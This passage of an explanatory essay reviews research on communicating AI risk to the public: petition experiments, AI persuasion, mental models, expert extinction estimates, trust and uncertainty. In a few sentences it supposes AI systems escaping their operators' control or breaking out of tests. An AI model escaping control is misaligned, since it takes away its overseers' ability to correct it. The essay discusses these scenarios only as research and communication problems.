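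Leach and colleagues studied 24,785 petitions on Change.org and posts on X that linked to them, according to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*. Posts that expressed moral outrage spread further, but outrage did not predict how many signatures a petition received, according to the University of Kent's *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*. This study is also observational, and it measured the language of posts, not readers' feelings. It doesn't refute the link between anger and action, but it suggests that a campaigner who judges an angry post by its shares may overestimate what the post achieves.

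### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics instead object that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and false information. If that were true, an extinction warning would do damage even if it mobilised people.

For a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the US. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about various risks.

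The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with, and they stayed that way. This is good evidence against the objection that talk of catastrophe distracts individual readers from immediate harms. It doesn't cover competition for newspaper space or parliamentary time, where covering extinction does leave less room for other issues.

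The experiments also show that extinction messages can raise concern about AI, an effect the rankings tend to obscure. But such concern is already common, and it is unclear whether any of the newly worried readers would have signed something.

#### Has concern about losing control fallen?

Campaigners who want to drop extinction messages sometimes add that the messages have been failing over time. They say concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, write that concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls, and they cite the foundation's own report as one of their sources.

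The fall is probably not real, or at least not that large. The foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. One survey can't show a change over two years, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll that asked a different question or covered different countries. Wording alone can produce a gap of that size, as it did between the Quinnipiac and Ipsos polls on human survival in autumn 2026.

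There isn't good evidence that worry about losing control of AI has held steady either, because a handful of polls with different wording can't show whether it has risen or fallen. Pew's regular question can't settle this because it is about AI in daily life, and someone could become much less worried about losing control of AI without changing their answer.

### Vivid stories

Many communicators use stories or pictures to try to make AI risk less abstract. The evidence suggests that vividness helps when people can imagine what is depicted happening to them, but may not help much otherwise.

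Trippenbach and colleagues varied both the theme and the style of their messages, and the theme mattered more. For jobs and children, a direct statement of the risk did better than a vivid story, an appeal to expert consensus or a claim that many other people were worried. In the climate trial, however, vivid pictures of floods close to home worked well. The reason may be that most people can more easily imagine a flood in their own street as their problem than a stranger's strange experience with an AI therapist. This is a guess, since the two studies differ in nearly every other way.

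The same paper uses Google searches to argue that real cases attract far more interest than warnings. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on extinction risk signed by many leading researchers. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, when the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. The paper accepts that search data is volatile and a poor guide to lasting mobilisation. A news story about a particular death also gives people more to look up than a one-sentence statement does.

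The paper suggests that messages about extinction fare so badly because of the fear of death and two other features of psychology. People underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling, so a story in which AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within a few years feels unrealistic. People also remember information better if it relates to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI. Its survey also can't distinguish these explanations from a simpler one, that many people think extinction is unlikely.

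The paper also raises an awkward counterexample. It counts *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, among the films that succeeded in raising concern about an issue and mobilising the public. It argues that nuclear war was easier to relate to because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The pictures probably did help, but the memories are a less convincing explanation, since most of those people lived in Europe and Asia, while the film was made for Americans, few of whom had ever been bombed. The film's success suggests that a vivid story about mass death can mobilise people who already accept that the danger is real. If so, extinction messages might work better after a serious AI incident than they do now.

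### Changing minds and getting signatures

The best evidence on how attitudes relate to action comes from a study in which AI tried to persuade people on topics other than AI. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the main groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The control group chatted about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

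The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, and they also improved people's attitudes to the petitions. But the versions that improved attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

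Some of the results for the eight strategies were:

| What the AI model concentrated on | Extra signatures, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the other seven strategies | +23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | +21.2 |
| Getting small commitments first, then larger ones | +20.6 |
| Giving factual information about the issue | +16.2 |

Factual information was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. People who said they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, on average across the strategies, but they weren't more likely to sign.

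Attitudes may still be related to action. The correlations compare eight strategies, not individual people. With so few data points, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any pattern harder to detect.

In a further analysis, the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but produced signatures mostly among people who had. Changing an opponent's mind is a different task from getting a supporter to act. Someone who moves from "strongly against" to "slightly against" has changed their attitude a lot but still won't sign.

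This is encouraging for AI campaigners, because large majorities already favour stronger rules. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk*, a guide for people who want to help, similarly says that most people already want companies to develop AI more carefully, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. If that is right, a campaigner may gain more from showing supporters how to contact a legislator than from giving them another reason to worry.

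Information still led about 16 more people in every hundred to sign, most of the increase achieved by the best strategy, so the result is less discouraging for explanatory messages than it looks. But it was hardly a fair test of explanation, because the model was told to persuade and could choose the facts that favoured the petition and leave out the rest.

A leaflet is also unlikely to match these numbers. The researchers paid people to take part, which guaranteed their attention, and a model can reply to each objection, which a leaflet can't do. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that getting people to engage at all is the main obstacle outside a survey. The very small effects of the COVID-19 advertisements on social media suggest they are right.

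### What a signature leaves out

A mobiliser might be satisfied with more signatures, but an explainer would want to know whether signers understood the petition. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much new information they had learned, but people can feel they have learned a lot from a one-sided conversation. A better test would ask them what the petition would change, what is uncertain and what the strongest argument against it is. Some people who answered well would presumably have decided not to sign.

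Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and recorded both their factual knowledge and their signatures on Change.org petitions. Respondents knew little, were mostly pessimistic about the effect on work, and wanted the government to act. People can evidently want a policy strongly without knowing much about the problem, so signatures and knowledge need to be measured separately.

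Research on public understanding tends to differ considerably from the message tests. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends explaining how people design and operate AI systems, so that the public sees that people can influence them. The institute explored such explanations in short interviews with 50 people in 2022 and another 50 in 2024, according to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute also wants policy change, but it studies how people think about AI as well as what they do.

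The petition experiments recorded people's reactions straight after the conversation, so they don't show whether people later regretted signing or lost trust in the sender. An exaggerated message might attract more signatures at first but damage the sender's credibility a year later if the predicted harm hasn't happened. Researchers could check this easily because everyone who signed had agreed to receive emails. They could count how many people unsubscribe and how many respond to the next request. They could also ask people whether they still trust the organisation after learning that the AI model had been instructed to persuade them.

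The largest gap in the evidence concerns measures that would burden the public. Signing a petition takes a minute, and people in the first petition experiment gave the organisation an extra 8 pence each. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these actions as relatively low-cost. Identity checks or an emergency shutdown would burden people far more, and someone who signs a petition for "AI safety" might oppose both. To test this, researchers could tell a random half of participants how the measure would burden them before asking for a signature, then ask everyone again once the restriction had taken effect.

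## How messages build understanding, and what understanding changes

The petition experiments counted signatures, which is the right test for a mobilising message. Writers of explanatory messages need to know how people come to understand a risk and what they do differently afterwards. One old answer is that people who understand a risk come to agree with the experts. Critics call this the deficit model, since it assumes that public resistance to a technology comes from a lack of knowledge.

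### Do people who know more agree with experts?

The deficit model grew out of surveys in the 1980s, which found that Americans and Europeans knew little textbook science. Scientists and governments were worried about growing public scepticism, and ignorance seemed the obvious cause. If so, teaching people about nuclear power or genetics would make them view it more favourably.

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) examined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Respondents answered true-or-false questions, such as whether all radioactivity is man-made, and gave their opinions of science. After allowing for age, sex and education, the average link between knowledge and attitudes was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship. Roughly speaking, someone who knows more than 84% of the population would have a more favourable attitude than 53% of it.

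The link varied with the subject, as these figures, worked out from the published estimates, show:

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Link |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

In surveys, people who know some biology are slightly more favourable to genetically modified food, while general knowledge is almost unrelated to their views. The surveys can't show whether knowing biology makes people more favourable, since people who already like a technology may read more about it.

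Allum and colleagues see "a grain of truth" in the deficit model, and Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a positive link between knowledge and attitudes in all but one of 144 countries. But the link is far too weak to suggest that a lesson in genetics would win over opponents of genetically modified food. Some earlier research that Allum and colleagues review suggests that knowledge can make opinions stronger without pushing them in one direction. In a 1992 British study, greater knowledge of agricultural biotechnology was associated with both very positive and very negative attitudes.

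People who warn about AI sometimes reverse the deficit model and assume that anyone who understood the technology would be alarmed, while some of the people who build it think that understanding it would calm people down. We have even less reason to expect understanding to produce agreement about AI than about genetically modified food, because AI experts disagree with each other about how large the danger is.

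### Finding out what people need to know

If more knowledge doesn't reliably change opinions, a communicator needs another way to decide which facts to include. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) argue in *Our Mental Models Approach* that a message should focus on "the things that people need to know but do not already". They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell the public, then pass the draft round a committee. If the message confuses or bores readers, communicators may conclude that the public is stupid.

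Their alternative, the mental models method, is named after the picture each person has of how a danger arises. AI-assisted hacking is a good example because people have to make decisions about it.

The communicator starts by mapping what experts know in an influence diagram, where arrows show which factors affect which others. Some of the material already exists. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, discuss an argument that releasing a model would not create an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument depends on two claims: that the model would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each claim suggests a branch of the diagram. The conventional branch might run like this:

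**capable model → working attack → unpatched device → break-in → stolen data or money**

The communicator then adds the things that could break the chain, such as restricted access at the start and software updates in the middle.

Researchers then interview lay people, which Morgan and colleagues call the critical first step in learning what people already know. The interviewer begins with a very open prompt, such as "Tell me what you think of when you hear that AI could help hackers", and then asks more about whatever the person mentions, because asking about software updates, for example, would reveal that they matter.

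The communicator compares the interviews with the diagram and looks for gaps that affect decisions. The beliefs in this table are invented, but they show how to sort them:

| Invented belief | What the expert diagram shows | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| "I wait a month in case an update has bugs" | Attackers can study the update to find the flaw it fixes | When to install updates |
| "Nobody would bother hacking me" | Attackers can search for weak devices automatically | Whether to take precautions |
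| "My medical records are safe if my phone is" | The hospital's server holds them | Whether to support security rules for hospitals |
| "The company locked the model away, so that's that" | Other developers may release a similar model | Whether to support restricted access, and for how long |
| "The AI thinks like a human hacker" | It works differently | None |

The last belief is wrong, and an AI researcher would probably want to correct it first. But the message can leave out the correction, because it wouldn't help anybody decide anything.

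A few dozen interviews show which beliefs exist, but not how common they are, so the communicator follows them with a questionnaire for a larger sample. If 60% of people delay updates and only 10% think that locking the model away solves the problem, the message should give most of its space to updates. That priority might change if the country were about to vote on restricting access.

Only then does the communicator write anything. A first draft for people at home could say:

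> When your phone offers a security update, install it that day. Criminals can use AI to work out from the update which flaw it fixes, then search for phones that still have the flaw. The update won't protect the records your hospital or bank keeps, which they have to secure themselves.

The communicator then tests the draft on the kind of people who will use it. They read it aloud and say what they think each sentence means. They also answer a question that requires them to use the information, such as what could go wrong if a friend waits two weeks to update. Some might misread the second sentence and conclude that updates help criminals and are best avoided. If several do, the communicator rewrites it and tests it again.

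Organisations understandably skip most of this, but Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan, not the Granger Morgan who led the book), point out that there is no other way to know what people need or how well a message works. People, including scientists, overestimate how well they understand one another.

The method suits political choices as well as personal ones. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin apply it to climate change, where people have to decide which policies to support and how to cope with the effects on their own lives. The method is harder to apply to frontier AI. A diagram of what models can do may be out of date before the interviews end, so it's better to build it around things that change slowly, such as how updates work. For the most extreme risks, there is also no single expert diagram to draw.

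### Informing without persuading

In 2020, Michael Blastland and colleagues published five rules for experts who want to inform people and leave the decision to them. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise the rules:

- Inform people's choice without pushing them towards one option.
- Give the benefits and the harms of each option, but don't present weak evidence as equal to strong evidence.
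- Say what is uncertain.
- Say how good the evidence is.
- Deal in advance with misunderstandings that are going round.

The Winton Centre, a research group in Cambridge, wants people to make up their own minds, "informed by the evidence, not persuaded by the communicator".

Kerr and colleagues tested the rules together. In their first experiment, British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine read either a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service website or a balanced rewrite with figures on side effects. The two groups were about equally willing to get vaccinated. In the second experiment, on nuclear power plants, readers of the persuasive text supported nuclear power more than readers of the balanced one.

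So balance may lose a campaigner some support or none, depending on the subject. It didn't reduce readers' overall trust in the information in either experiment. Most people in the vaccine experiment already thought the vaccines were safe and effective, which may have left less room for persuasion.

The vaccine experiment says little about whether the balanced text improved understanding. Readers only rated their own comprehension, and the groups gave similar ratings.

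### When experts' estimates differ widely

Researchers can count how often a vaccine causes side effects, but nobody can do that for human extinction. A communicator who follows the rules therefore has to explain a disagreement.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A campaigner could truthfully report that the average estimate was 16%, and a sceptic that at least half of the researchers said 5% or less. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, for example, the median would be 5%, but the highest answers would pull the mean up to 16.3%. If a journalist then invited only the researcher who said 80% and one who said 0% to debate, viewers wouldn't learn that most of the answers were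 much closer to 0% than to 80%.

Modest disagreements can produce differences this wide. Barrett and colleagues looked at a fragment of a safety argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, one had to be 99.3% confident in every part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Now suppose that an AI catastrophe would also need seven things to happen. One expert thinks each has a 90% chance if the earlier ones have happened, and another thinks each has a 60% chance:

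**0.9⁷ ≈ 48%**

**0.6⁷ ≈ 3%**

These experts agree that every step is more likely than not, yet one sounds terrified and the other relaxed. In reality, there may be several routes to a catastrophe, in which case multiplying the steps of one route underestimates the total risk. But the example suggests that readers will learn more from hearing which steps experts disagree about than from hearing only the final percentages.

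Readers also need to know how much confidence to put in a number. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine have come true 19 times out of 20. Nobody has a record like that for human extinction. A message that followed the five rules might say:

> AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. In a 2023 survey, at least half put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5% or less, but some gave much higher figures. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. Some researchers expect companies to build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. Others doubt that such systems are close, or expect engineers to solve the problems as they arise. Pausing training could give safety researchers more time, but it would also delay useful products and might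 fail if some countries refused to take part.

The sentence about measurements is there because readers are likely to mistake "5%" for the result of a calculation. The message also gives the case against a pause, which a mobiliser would probably cut.

When there is no reliable number for a risk, a communicator can still say where harm is likely to arise. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) suggest this for chatbots in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, because nobody can say how often a question to a chatbot leads to harm. For a system that might escape its operators' control, a communicator could describe what would make escape easier, such as unsupervised access to other computers.

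### A talk about extinction at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

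Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

That overstates the change, because people chose between wide bands and the median moved up only one band. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

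Newcomers moved the most (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before):

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The audience was far from typical. People who come to an evening talk about a book with that title are likely to take its argument seriously, and 93% of this audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. We therefore can't tell from the study how much the same talk would change the mind of someone who hadn't chosen to come.

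The study also had no control group. Little else could have changed people's views of AI in about an hour, but some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the matched results make the talk look more persuasive than it was. A better study would take everyone who signed up, randomly assign half of them to a different talk, ideally one by a sceptic, and survey everyone again a month later.

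Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sense of greater clarity. Successful persuasion would produce the same pattern. Newcomers and experts began the evening with similar estimates, but by the end the newcomers' were higher. If newcomers had been catching up with what the experts knew, one might expect them to stay close to the experts' view. This doesn't prove that the talk misled them, since there were only ten experts, and people who have thought about a subject for years have less reason to change their minds in one evening. The survey didn't ask anyone to explain the argument or the best reply to it, so it can't show what they understood.

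### Risk information about chatbots

Zhou and colleagues randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups and showed them all the same five conversations in which a chatbot gave health advice. The control group got only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four groups first read cards that described particular risks, each with an example of a bad answer and what was wrong with it. The cards covered either health risks or general ones, with or without an explanation of how chatbots produce their answers.

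The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health reduced it more than general ones. Explaining how chatbots work had no clear effect. The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

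The participants' comments help explain why. Many wrote that people should check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. Zhou and colleagues call this "caution without clear action". Some participants also drew the wrong lesson from an example, including one who thought a chatbot had obtained a real person's medical records.

Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about AI trusted chatbots most and felt surest about when to use them. If the cards made some low scorers less confident, that may be an improvement. To find out, the researchers would have to check whether people made better decisions, such as asking a pharmacist about a dose instead of relying on the chatbot. People who did well on the quiz were more confident with the cards than without them, which suggests that risk information is most useful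 to people who already know something. But this finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and two questions are a very rough measure of knowledge.

The cards may have been part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues took the wording from lists of risks that researchers had compiled for other experts, and they acknowledge that some of it may have been hard for ordinary readers. With the mental models method, they would have started from a decision the reader faces, such as whether to ask a chatbot about a new medicine.

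Komissarov (2026) argues in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that people also need practice. In his courses, students see AI fail and learn when to accept an answer, check it or ask a human expert. This gives them the clear action that the cards lacked, but so far the evidence that it works comes from his own informal observations.

### Opinions after time and discussion

Deliberative polls and citizens' panels give people hours or days to consider an issue, while a leaflet gets a minute of their attention. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. A citizens' jury is smaller and usually ends with recommendations or a vote.

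With more time to consider a question about AI, people can give answers that depend on how it is used. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people each. They spent five days considering whether an organisation should use a more accurate AI system that can't explain its decisions or a less accurate one that can. For health care, the jurors preferred accuracy. In the other cases, they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. A single poll question on whether AI should be able to explain itself would have missed this difference.

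Larger exercises have found similarly conditional opinions. Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. Most participants accepted that a chatbot could behave like a human or use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew. Meta sells chatbots and helped to organise the poll, which may have influenced which questions were left out. That year, the People's Panel on AI brought together 11 members of the British public around the time of the government's AI Safety Summit. They called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens involved.

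This evidence suggests that ordinary people can handle trade-offs that campaigners often leave out, but it doesn't show whether informed people become more or less worried about AI. Deliberation is less useful for informing a country, because the millions of people who don't take part learn nothing. The juries and the Meta poll also didn't cover pauses in training or systems that escape control, on which the experts briefing participants would disagree much more.

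### When understanding leads to action

A mobiliser could object that understanding rarely leads people to act, and the evidence partly supports this. In the British petition experiments, factual information was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. In the chatbot experiment, people became more cautious but did not know what to do.

Information leads to action when people already want the result and lack only a fact. Someone who wants to keep their savings and learns that criminals can study an update has a reason to install it tonight. The COVID-19 advertisements were good at teaching people where to get a vaccine, which helps those who have already decided to have one. Even in the chatbot experiment, people who read the cards became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, where an alternative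 was readily available. For emotional companionship, the cards made no clear difference.

A missing fact is seldom the only obstacle to a pause in training or restricted access, because people also disagree about how much risk or delay is acceptable. Understanding may therefore improve their judgement without making them more active. This still has practical value, and some would argue that people are owed it before they consent to a burden. For example, understanding could help people judge two hypothetical bills. The first would require independent tests before companies release a powerful model. The second would ban a model that anyone can already download, which would do little to keep it from criminals.

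| Invented support for each bill | Independent tests | Ban on a model already in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 60% | 60% |
| Mobilising message about the danger | 75% | 75% |
| Explanatory message | 70% | 35% |

The mobilising message wins more support for both bills, including the one that hardly works. The explanatory message helps people tell the bills apart. Researchers could run this experiment with real messages by asking people about a well-designed measure and a poorly designed one, instead of measuring support for "AI safety" in general. Real results might favour the explanatory message less than these invented ones do, since a long message could confuse people. If Parliament were voting next week on the first bill alone, a campaigner with these numbers would still choose the mobilising message.

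## What each kind of message does to trust

Governments, laboratories and most campaign groups will want people to believe their future messages, so a warning that wins support today may still be a bad idea if it makes later ones less credible. A campaign that closes down after one message can ignore this risk.

### Motives and competence

The psychologists Timothy Earle, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher distinguish trust from confidence. In their model, trust is a judgement about someone's intentions and values that makes people willing to depend on that person. Confidence is an expectation, based on experience or evidence, that things will go as predicted. A gambler can be confident that a casino will pay a winning bet without believing that it cares about his interests.

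People also interpret someone's performance in light of what they think that person intends. If a laboratory admits that a model broke out of a test, someone who thinks the laboratory means well may see an honest mistake, while someone who thinks it only wants to beat its rivals will see recklessness. Earle and his colleagues therefore expect trust to survive failures that would destroy confidence.

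Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) make a similar distinction in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, arguing that public trust in AI depends on confidence in the intentions behind it and confidence that it works reliably. They wrote the paper for the Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, but the distinction is just as useful to people who want slower adoption. A developer that publishes excellent test results gives people a reason to think it is competent, but little reason to think it would delay a profitable model.

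The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust those who are honest, competent and reliable and distrust those who aren't, so she objects to treating more trust as the goal. Fraudsters are often very good at winning trust. Polls can measure whether people trust a source, but not whether it deserves that trust. If a company hides its failures, the public is right to distrust it. O'Neill advises anyone who wants trust to give people evidence they can check.

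### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine living near a nuclear power station and rate how much each of 45 news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news. Slovic thought this was partly because bad events, like an accident on a particular day, are easy to notice, whereas good management mostly consists of nothing happening.

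The comparison is a bit unfair, since an accident is a bigger event than a year of careful record-keeping. Nuclear power was also unpopular, and people who already dislike something may discount good news about it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tested this in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news, but people tended to interpret events in line with what they already thought of the technology. Slovic's claim probably holds on average, but how much trust a piece of news destroys depends on the listener's existing views.

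Slovic's students did respond strongly to one piece of good news, the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. People didn't have to trust the managers, because the board could overrule them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators would be much more like Slovic's board if they could stop a release.

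### Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks

Describing a vaccine's unpleasant side effects may lead fewer people to accept it. If a health authority just tells people not to worry, they may accept the vaccine but trust the authority less when they find out about the side effects. The best evidence on this choice comes from *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021).

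Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Some participants read vague, reassuring text about a COVID-19 vaccine, while others read text that openly gave favourable, neutral or unfavourable facts about it. The researchers then compared people's willingness to accept the vaccine, trust in the health authorities and belief in conspiracy theories.

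Openness about unfavourable facts made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. When the facts were neutral or favourable, openness increased support for the vaccine. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

So the authority faces a trade-off only when the side effects are serious, because it can describe mild ones and gain support. Describing serious side effects will lose it some support, but being vague isn't a good way to keep that support. The result for conspiracy theories also makes sense, since someone who notices that a leaflet avoids a question may wonder why.

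Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, goes further in Medical Xpress' *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* (2021), saying that "openness ensures long-term trust" and that authorities will need this trust for revaccination or the next crisis. That is plausible, but these experiments can't establish it, because they compared people's reactions to a text and didn't follow them into another crisis. We also don't know whether the extra trust would lead enough additional people to accept a later vaccine to offset the refusals of this one. If the first disease is deadly and the next crisis is twenty years away, an official could reasonably care more about acceptance now.

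Vague reassurance may do worse in real life than it did in the experiments. Participants read one text and then answered questions, but a patient might hear about the side effects from a neighbour a week later and realise that the authority had left them out.

Vague reassurance is one alternative to openness. Another is a mobilising message that is specific and accurate but gives only one side. In the nuclear power experiment by Kerr and colleagues, the persuasive text won more support than the balanced one even though readers rated it as less trustworthy. A mobiliser can therefore gain support and lose some credibility with the same message, and a poll that measures only support would not show the loss.

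The balanced text did best with people who weren't already in favour, the group a persuasive campaign most needs to reach. In the same team's vaccine experiment, people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy than the persuasive text, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265 (almost 35%) said that scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 91% of those 265 blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People don't always know why they became sceptical, and blaming officials is an easy answer. But the 91% figure is a useful warning to explainers that a message can disclose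 everything and still lose people who can't follow it.

### Stating uncertainty

Experts often worry that people will think they are incompetent if they admit to being unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In one version, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

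The table shows the combined effects across the four experiments, in standard deviations, compared with people who saw no mention of uncertainty:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A range of numbers | −0.15 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range made people trust the number slightly less, which is reasonable, since they had learned it was less exact than it looked. It had almost no effect on their trust in the source. The sentence reduced trust more, perhaps because readers couldn't tell from it whether the real figure might be off by a thousand or a million. Just calling a number "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make people see the number as uncertain.

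The researchers expected more trouble with immigration figures, because the British disagree strongly about immigration. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but a mention of uncertainty affected them much as it affected everyone else.

The BBC then let the team run an experiment on its news website. Readers saw an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as an estimated 3.9%, or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the others did. The respondents already rated the statisticians highly, which may have made their trust easier to keep.

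Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same in a 10,519-person survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

Averages can hide opposite reactions to the same message. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier work by Johnson and Slovic on environmental health risks. In one of their studies, about a third of participants thought that discussing a range made the government look less competent. A later analysis that included the same data found that 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

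The main problem in applying this to frontier AI is that all these numbers describe things statisticians can measure. There is a true number of unemployed people, and the range shows how close the estimate probably is to the true number. AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements, so a range would only show how much they disagree. Readers might reasonably conclude that nobody knows, and trust the experts less on this question. The experiments still support giving ranges for things testers can measure, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network.

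Communicators can also express too much uncertainty. In 2025 the CDC replaced a web page saying vaccines don't cause autism with one saying a link couldn't be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which researchers showed some of them the old version and others the new one. People who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the health authority less.

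This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because the new page suggested doubt where the research is fairly clear. The equivalent for AI would be saying that nobody knows whether AI can help hackers. There is plenty of evidence that it can, so that claim would give readers a less accurate picture, even if it sounds modest.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

A warning can also reduce trust when the danger doesn't arrive, as happened after the swine flu programme. Weather forecasters have the best data on this because they issue thousands of warnings and can soon see which were right.

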